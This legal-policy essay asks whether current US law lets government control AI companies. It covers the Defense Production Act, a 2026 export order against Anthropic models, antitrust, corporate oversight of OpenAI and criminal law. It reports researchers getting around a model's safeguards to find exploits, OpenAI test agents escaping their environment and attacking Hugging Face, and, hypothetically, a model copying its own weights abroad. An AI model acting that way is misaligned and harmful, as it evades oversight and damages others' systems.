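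In 1952 the Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but Truman did not use that power when he seized the steel mills. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let the power expire in 1953. A President who seized a data centre today could not rely on it, and a court might well place the seizure in one of the two weaker categories of presidential power in Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence.

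The President can still seize a plant under a section of the Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription, if its owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed, President George H. W. Bush authorised officials to use that section for the Gulf War. The section covers "articles or materials", which may or may not include an AI model. The government may run a seized plant only to produce what it needs, so an official who wanted to switch off a data centre would need another legal basis.

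*Youngstown* is good evidence that American law binds officials as well as companies. A President at war obeyed the Court and returned the mills. The case also shows that timing can favour the government, because the President kept legal possession of the mills for most of the eight weeks the case took.

### Whether the Act can stop a company

Congress designed the Defense Production Act to get goods to the armed forces. But the argument that existing law makes private control of decisive AI legitimate depends on the government having the power to stop a company from building or keeping a capability. Title III cannot provide that power, because a company can turn down the money. Officials could use Section 705 to learn that a dangerous project exists, but they would need another power to stop it.

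Priority orders could delay a project. Suppose a company needs its whole data centre for 90 days to train a model, and the Pentagon orders enough work to fill half the machines. Training would then take 180 days. The government would have to be willing to pay for that work, and the company could finish sooner by renting computers elsewhere. Officials could also delay a project by giving defence customers first claim on Nvidia's chips, though an AI company would keep the chips it already had.

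Allocation comes closest to a power to forbid. Under the Commerce regulations, an allocation order can direct a company to stop producing an item, or prohibit it from using a facility for a particular purpose. On its face, that prohibition could cover a training run. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the closure of gold mines it considered inessential, under a wartime statute that let the President allocate materials and facilities much as section 101 does.

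The purpose of that order makes it hard to use as a precedent for stopping AI training. The board wanted the miners and their equipment for copper and other metals that the war required, and had no objection to gold itself. An order to stop training a model because the model would be dangerous would free computing power that the government might not need. The government's lawyers would have to argue that preventing a capability "promotes the national defense" in the same way as supplying one. The words allow that reading, and a court might defer to the President in an emergency. But the regulations reserve allocation for shortages, and the major questions doctrine would be at its strongest, because the President would be using a law about supplies to create a power to license AI research.

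The Act might do more to stop a company getting far ahead of the state. If officials learned that a laboratory had a much better model than those it sold, they could order access to it for defence. However, the company could reject the order because it does not yet supply the unreleased model, unless Commerce directed otherwise. The dispute about new products would then begin again, with more at stake.

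Such an order would also leave the company with everything it had built. A manufacturer that delivers a tank no longer has it, but an AI company that delivers model weights hands over a copy, and no provision of the Act plainly requires it to delete the original.

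## What export controls can stop

In June 2026 the government used export law to take AI models away from the public, which it has never done with the Defense Production Act. On the Commerce Secretary's orders, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models within hours, and it fully restored them only after two and a half weeks of talks with officials. Of everything officials did that year, this is the best evidence that elected government can already control an AI company. How far it supports the reply from existing law depends on whether the statute gave the Secretary this power, and whether he could use it against a model that a company keeps to itself.

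### How the Export Control Reform Act works

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so it does not depend on stopgap funding bills to stay in force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

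The Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), largely determine what the government can do with it. An *item* is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner. It also exports technology or source code by releasing either to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, because the law treats showing a controlled design to a French engineer in San Francisco as an export to France. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

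Most items can be exported without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover nearly everything in the United States, apart from exclusions such as published information, but an exporter needs a licence only where a further rule requires one. Officials can create that requirement by adding an item to a public list. They can also do it without publishing a rule, by sending a company an *is-informed letter* that tells it a licence is needed, as they did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has sent these private letters fairly regularly about particular buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment in China, often before publicly restricting those buyers.

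In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added certain model weights to the public list of controlled exports. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, and it has not enforced the control on weights. Anthropic needed no export licence to offer the new models it released a year later.

### Eighteen days in June

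Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the first model of its class that ordinary customers could use, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Anthropic had previously offered Mythos only to selected partners because of its hacking skills.

Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and the flaws were minor.

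Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that is not a neutral source because it represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order.

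Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. The problem, it said, essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not meet that standard.

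Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

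In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and offered the company no hearing or appeal.

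### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Each has a limit that is hard to reconcile with the order.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, codified in Title 50, allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Congress named notice to one person as an example of such a control, so an is-informed letter is a proper way to use the power. But the section covers only technology that officials have identified as essential to national security through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. Lutnick sent his letter three days after the models came out, which was too soon to have run that process for them. Commerce could still argue that officials had previously identified a broader technology that included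 the models.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and notice process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not approve an is-informed letter. He may be right about the letter, but that does not explain how Commerce had identified the technology that section 4817 allows it to control.

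The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Regulations, does not depend on an interagency process. It lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports of any item when there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied to all foreigners everywhere, including in allied countries. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

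Commerce could reply that only a worldwide rule would keep the models from a Chinese intelligence officer, who can open an account from any country under a false name. This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but weaker for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick did not exempt those employees until 26 June.

Neither provision therefore clearly supports the order as a whole. Section 4817 could justify a worldwide control, but only after a process that Commerce apparently did not carry out for these models. Section 744.22(b) requires no such process but applies to particular countries. The members of Congress also asked about section 4813(a)(15), under which Commerce sets up ways to notify individual companies that they need a licence. That section might help the government, but a court could well read it as a rule about notice that does not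 expand which exports Commerce may restrict.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under either provision, Commerce can require a licence only for an export, a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, a computer in the United States can run the model and send back an answer without the weights leaving the country. To require a licence for this exchange, Commerce had to treat it as an export of the model.

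*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling. The model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic employees who are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents. Those employees might include researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

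Commerce might instead control dangerous answers. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, the answer might count as technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help someone make.

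On the broadest reading, any use of the model from abroad, or by a foreigner in the United States, is an export. Anthropic understood the order this way, but this reading is the hardest to defend. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a company releases technology when it lets a foreign person inspect something that reveals the technology, or passes it on in speech or writing. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question sees neither its weights nor its source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

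The government's best answer is *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability, giving a rival access to the model may amount to slowly releasing it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work out the source code from object code, yet the regulations say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison favours Anthropic, but the company has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities through distillation, so officials had reason to worry about it.

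In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not give Commerce this power. But a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an older statute means, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The bureau's opinions are better evidence that Commerce lacks the power, although the bureau could revise them.

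On balance, Commerce had good authority to control who received the weights, but its authority to control who used the models was doubtful. Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the one behind the supply-chain risk designation. But he thinks Congress should write a proper licensing framework if the government is going to switch models on and off.

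### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal technology and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

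Legion also argued that AI models and their answers are "informational materials". The emergency-powers statute behind most American sanctions protects such materials, including books and films, from export bans. The Harvard Law Review essay says the export regulations contain no such protection, but section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act appears to carry over the sanctions statute's exclusions. If a judge accepted that reading and also agreed that a model is informational material, Commerce would lose much more than its power over remote access.

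No judge got that far. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. The government therefore did not have to defend the power in court, but it has shown other companies that it can use it. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary testing route in Executive Order 14409.

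This limits how much the case supports the reply from existing law. In June an official serving an elected President controlled what Anthropic could sell, but it is uncertain whether Congress had given him that authority.

### What the order achieved

The June order is good evidence against the worry that law enforcement is always too slow for AI. Once the Secretary sent the letter, the models stayed off while the two sides argued, so any delay hurt the company rather than the government. The order also changed how Anthropic behaved, which the Pentagon's designation had not done. The company improved its safeguards and agreed to give the government early access to future models.

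However, Anthropic's staff did the switching off. No officer entered a data centre, and nobody learned what would happen if the company refused. The case shows that a company obeyed quickly when it meant to obey and still depended on its investors, cloud providers and customers.

Officials were also dealing with a product that anyone could examine. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. Amazon, an investor in the company, could then try to break them. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses such risks. Either way, officials knew that the model existed and had some idea of what it could do.

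Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in time. A company that had checked its customers' citizenship when they signed up could have kept both models running for Americans and kept using them itself with American staff. Companies now have a reason to build such checks, and if they do, a similar order will stop much less.

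The order also did not remove the ability that worried officials. Spencer Fane reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 and an older Claude model could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had done, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have had better evidence that it did not publish. But if Anthropic was right, customers could still buy much the same ability from OpenAI while Fable 5 was shut off.

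Foreigners bore much of the burden. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. People in those countries could not vote for or against the officials responsible, so Bostrom's worry about who is left out of an American state project applies to American regulation too.

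### A model that the company never releases

The legitimacy objection is mostly about a different situation, in which a company keeps its best systems to itself. This is Cotra's second route to power over the state. Suppose an American company trains a model in an American data centre and decides never to offer it to anyone. Only US citizens work with it, and they use it to design a more powerful successor. The Commerce Secretary finds out and sends the company the June letter, now naming the new model.

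The company could carry on. Nobody is sending anything abroad or sharing it with a foreign person, so there is no export to license. The table shows how the order applies to different things the company might do.

| Activity | Does the order reach it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US citizens use the model in the company's American offices | No | No item leaves and no foreign person receives one |
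| The company trains the model further or uses it to build a successor | No | Development inside the country is not an export |
| The company copies the weights to another American data centre | No | An "in-country transfer" takes place within a foreign country |
| An employee takes the weights abroad on a laptop | Yes | Taking an item out of the country is an export |
| The company copies the weights to a data centre in Norway | Yes | Sending an item out of the country is an export |
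| The company shows the weights to a foreign-national engineer in California | Very probably | This is a deemed export if the weights are technology |
| The same engineer only asks the model questions | Disputed | Using a model may not release its technology |
| The company sells access to customers abroad | Disputed | This was the untested claim of June 2026 |

Lutnick's June letter listed "transfer (in-country)" among the things that needed a licence. Congress defined the term as a change in an item's use or user "within the same foreign country", but a reader who takes it to cover movements inside the United States could misunderstand the third row.

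The order is useful to the government in the cases it does cover. A licence requirement would let officials stop a company from keeping weights abroad, as Bostrom recommends. It would also cover sharing the weights with a subsidiary in London, since the law treats a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person even if Americans own it. It would keep foreign researchers from getting the weights, at least, but Rozenshtein warns that such a control would make it very hard for AI companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

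At present, then, a company would have to keep foreign researchers off its most important project to put itself in the position of the example, and that would be a major sacrifice. The sacrifice would be smaller if AI took over more of the research, because a company that needed only a few dozen people could more easily staff the project with citizens alone.

Commerce would also have to learn about the model and write a new letter. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it would not have covered a successor automatically. Anthropic's later promises mainly concern models it releases, and a company that never plans a release may never have to provide early access.

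Government lawyers could also look to section 4813(a)(10) of the Act, which lets Commerce inspect, search, detain or seize "items, in any form, that are subject to controls". The section does not clearly require that anyone be about to export the item, so read literally it might let officials seize controlled weights from a company that had no plans to export them. But Congress allowed Commerce to use its powers only to further the policy of the Act, which is about exports and certain dealings with weapons. A judge would probably want to see some risk that the weights would leave the country. The risk of theft by foreign spies might be enough for an inspection, but it would be harder to justify permanent seizure on that basis.

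The Act also covers some work by Americans even when no item crosses a border. Section 4813(d) requires a US person to get a licence for activities that may support the design, production or use of certain weapons, including missiles, nuclear explosives and chemical or biological weapons. Commerce must refuse the licence if the work would contribute materially to such a weapon. The section does not expressly require the weapon to be foreign, so officials could try to apply it to a company that used its private model to design missiles in Nevada, unless another law or agency had authorised the work. A court might limit the section to foreign weapons programmes because it is part of an export statute. Even on the wide reading, the section covers only a short list of weapons, which does not include hacking software or more capable AI models.

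The omission of hacking matters because a company could attempt it without a factory. If the company's model broke into a server in Germany and copied its own weights there, the company might have made an illegal export. But if the model broke into a Pentagon network in Virginia, nothing would have left the country, so the government would have to rely on criminal law after the attack.

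## Antitrust, corporate and criminal law after the fact

An American company that trains a model in the United States with private money, and keeps it, can stay outside export controls, but antitrust, corporate and criminal law still bind it. Officials mostly use these laws after someone has done wrong. The laws therefore help make private control of decisive AI legitimate only if holding such power is itself a wrong, or if fear of punishment would stop people from acquiring it or turning it on the state.

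### Lawful monopolies

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to monopolise a market or try to. Since *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), courts have asked whether a company has monopoly power in a particular market and whether it gained or kept that power by improper means, such as contracts that shut rivals out. A company does nothing illegal if it becomes a monopoly through a better product, shrewder management or luck. Judges reason that companies would have less cause to compete if the law punished the winner. Google bases its appeal in a monopoly case on this rule, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)).

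The rule protects the kind of AI company that worries Cotra, a laboratory that pulls far ahead through better research. Its lead stays lawful however large it grows. The laboratory would risk antitrust liability if it had, for example, paid cloud providers to refuse to serve its competitors.

Monopoly power, the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals in a market, also differs from decisive power. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may have no market share, so antitrust officials might find nothing to object to even if the model could disable an army.

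Merger review is a form of prior control. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars a company from buying another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and since 1976 companies have had to notify the Justice Department and the FTC of large deals and wait, usually 30 days, before closing them. Officials can use that time to investigate and ask a judge to block the deal. Merger review could therefore stop a leading laboratory from buying its closest rival, which would help keep several suppliers in the market and let the government use one company's AI to check another's.

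But a company that grows through its own research has no merger to report to regulators. Looser ties between companies are also harder to police. In 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry examined how such partnerships affect competition and did not undo any of them.

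### The Google search case as a measure of speed

The government's case over Google's search monopoly is the best recent guide to how long antitrust enforcement takes when the company fights. It took 45 months to get a ruling that Google had broken the law, and the case continued after that.

| Step | Date | Months since the suit (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Justice Department sues | October 2020 | 0 |
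| Judge Amit Mehta rules against Google | August 2024 | 45 |
| He decides the remedy | September 2025 | 58 |
| The remedy takes effect | February 2026 | 63 |
| Experts are still advising him on how Google should share its search results | November 2026 | 73 |
| The appeals court hears argument | January 2027 (scheduled) | 75 |

Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and Google may still pay Apple to offer its search engine on iPhones. By late May, Google had not had to hand over any data, because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms or even which companies counted as competitors (MacRumors (2026), *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*). That month Mehta refused to suspend part of his judgment during the appeal (The Legal 500 (2026),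 *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*). In November the committee told him that Google could feasibly share search results with AI companies (Koenig (2026), *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*), and the loser can then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

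The market changed during the litigation. Google objects to giving data to companies such as OpenAI because, it says, their AI products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers.

A late remedy can also leave a company with the gains from its illegal conduct. *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that federal enforcers have asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that sued alongside them complain that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Similarly, an AI company that had gained its lead illegally would still have its model even if a judge forbade the contracts it had used.

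The government's other monopoly case against Google, over advertising technology, moved somewhat faster. The Justice Department sued in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema decided the remedy about 43 months later, in September 2026. She too refused to order a sale, and imposed rules on Google's conduct with six years of supervision.

To get a temporary order while an antitrust case is pending, the government has to persuade a judge early on that it is likely to win, which is difficult in cases that depend on years of contracts and market data.

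Breaking up an AI company would be unusual because a judge could give each successor a full copy of the model weights. The two companies could then compete, and the state could use one against the other, which would check the power of both. But the breakup would not answer the objection that no private company should hold such a model, because two companies would then hold it.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

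Antitrust law can also hinder restraint by AI companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly looks like one. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. Six days later, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but argue that competitors may not decide among themselves to compete less.

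The subscribers can cite a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. But the subscribers must first prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one.

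Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, OpenAI's Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

A legal route to such a waiver already exists in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Mondaq describes in a guide for companies. It works as follows:

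1. The President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, starts the process and consults the industry.
2. The companies and the sponsoring agency draw up a voluntary agreement. They normally meet in public, unless defence or confidentiality requires otherwise.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defence purpose and that nothing less restrictive would reasonably achieve it.
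4. Companies that then act within the agreement have a defence if someone sues them under the antitrust laws, as long as they did not set out to violate those laws.
5. The Attorney General reports on the agreement to Congress and the President every year.

The second Trump administration has used section 708 for munitions makers and nuclear fuel producers, but not for AI. No court has published a decision on how far the protection extends, so an AI company that relied on it would be taking some risk.

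Section 708 supports the argument that existing law makes private control legitimate better than most of the statutes its proponents cite. Rivals cannot authorize their own cooperation, and officials who answer to an elected President must explain publicly why the country needs the agreement. But Section 708 only permits companies to cooperate, so if one leading company declined to join, it could race ahead while the others lawfully slowed down. The executive also has to start the process, and President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

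### The FTC's investigation

The FTC can act against AI companies without proving a monopoly, because it also enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice counts as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt.

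On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone.

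The FTC has not said that it found any violation. If it found a first offence, it would usually order the company to change its practices, with fines only if the company broke the order. Such an order could still be demanding, since the FTC has made companies delete models. But the FTC's powers are best suited to products. If a company never sells a model, it has no customers to mislead about it, and the FTC would have to show that the model was likely to injure consumers in some other way.

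### Whom directors serve

Corporate law governs the people who run a company. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. But directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if that would be profitable, and they must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks.

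These duties protect the company and its stockholders. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder proceed with a lawsuit alleging that the directors had no system for overseeing food safety. The injury at issue was the company's financial loss, and the victims' families had to rely on other law. Only a stockholder could bring a similar suit against an AI company's board for ignoring a dangerous model, and stockholders may be the people who gain most from the danger.

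Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the interests of the people each company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, even if the charter names all of humanity as the beneficiary. They generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million.

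Nonprofits are different because a state attorney general can enforce their purposes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The nonprofit later set up a business that it controlled, and in 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated because he supervises nonprofits with assets in his state.

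Under pressure from both of them, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In late October 2025 they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and must ignore the stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would let through.
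- OpenAI gives Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and its senior managers meet that office every quarter if asked.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes over California's terms.

The last two conditions come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Together, the conditions amount to prior control over a leading AI company, which elected officials obtained under existing law. This episode supports the reply better than any other in corporate law.

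This example is hard to generalise from, however. Jennings and Bonta had this power because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure. They would have had no similar power over a company founded for profit by a few investors, such as Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit may also give up its controlling shares if its board decides to. The memorandum entitles Bonta to notice and time to review such a step but does not expressly give him a veto, though he reserved his legal rights.

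OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe duties to the mission and to its "public beneficiaries", but a person in Nairobi who thinks the directors have failed in those duties must hope that an American state official agrees. California and Delaware, home to about 12 per cent of Americans, elect those officials. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also bargained for his own constituents by securing a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

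### The conditions in practice

When OpenAI's restructuring deal was announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why.

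In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee. It also found no sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to help the committee's part-time members.

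These models were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. But the memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, including in development, which might have been enough if the committee had known in time.

The two boards also remain nearly the same. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. The second of the two who don't, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline. The nine on both boards owe loyalty to the mission and to a company whose investors want a return. The conditions settle which comes first on safety questions, but the directors still have to decide what counts as a safety question.

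State officials have since moved from negotiation to enforcement. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served OpenAI with a subpoena. Two weeks later Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued both the company and the nonprofit he had relied on to supervise it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards or monitoring, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair business practices. OpenAI responds that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

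The AI agents carried out the attack in about two and a half days. Bonta went to court about four months later, which is quick for a case of this kind.

### What crime decisive AI would be

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, mostly covers people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer. OpenAI has described its agents' behaviour at Hugging Face as "dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). If that is accurate, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who intended the break-in. Bonta does not have to prove that anyone intended it, because his case is civil.

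Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, federal courts have convicted companies of crimes that their employees committed at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. A convicted company pays fines and may have to accept a court-appointed monitor. But this rule is based on an employee's crime, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. As companies hand more work to AI, more of what they do may fall outside the criminal law unless prosecutors can trace it to a person's intention.

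Congress sometimes makes possession alone a crime, as it does for nuclear weapons and for biological agents of a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification. No comparable federal law covers AI models. A company might commit a crime while building decisive AI, for example by stealing data or weapon designs, but it would apparently commit none by having it. A defender of the companies would conclude that executives have done nothing wrong, while a critic would conclude that criminal law fails to address private possession of decisive AI, which is what the critic considers illegitimate.

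The law allows prosecutors to act before an attack succeeds. A person is guilty of an attempt if he intends a crime and takes a substantial step towards it. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people and, under the general federal statute, some act to carry it out. Seditious conspiracy covers people who plan to use force to overthrow the government or to resist the execution of its laws, and carries up to 20 years in prison. So executives who agreed to use their company's AI against the armed forces would be guilty of a crime even before they attacked anyone.

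Prosecutors would still need to prove what the executives intended. A company planning a coup would buy chips, train models and study the weaknesses of computer networks, but so would a company selling security software. Without an incriminating message or a witness, the preparations could look like ordinary business.

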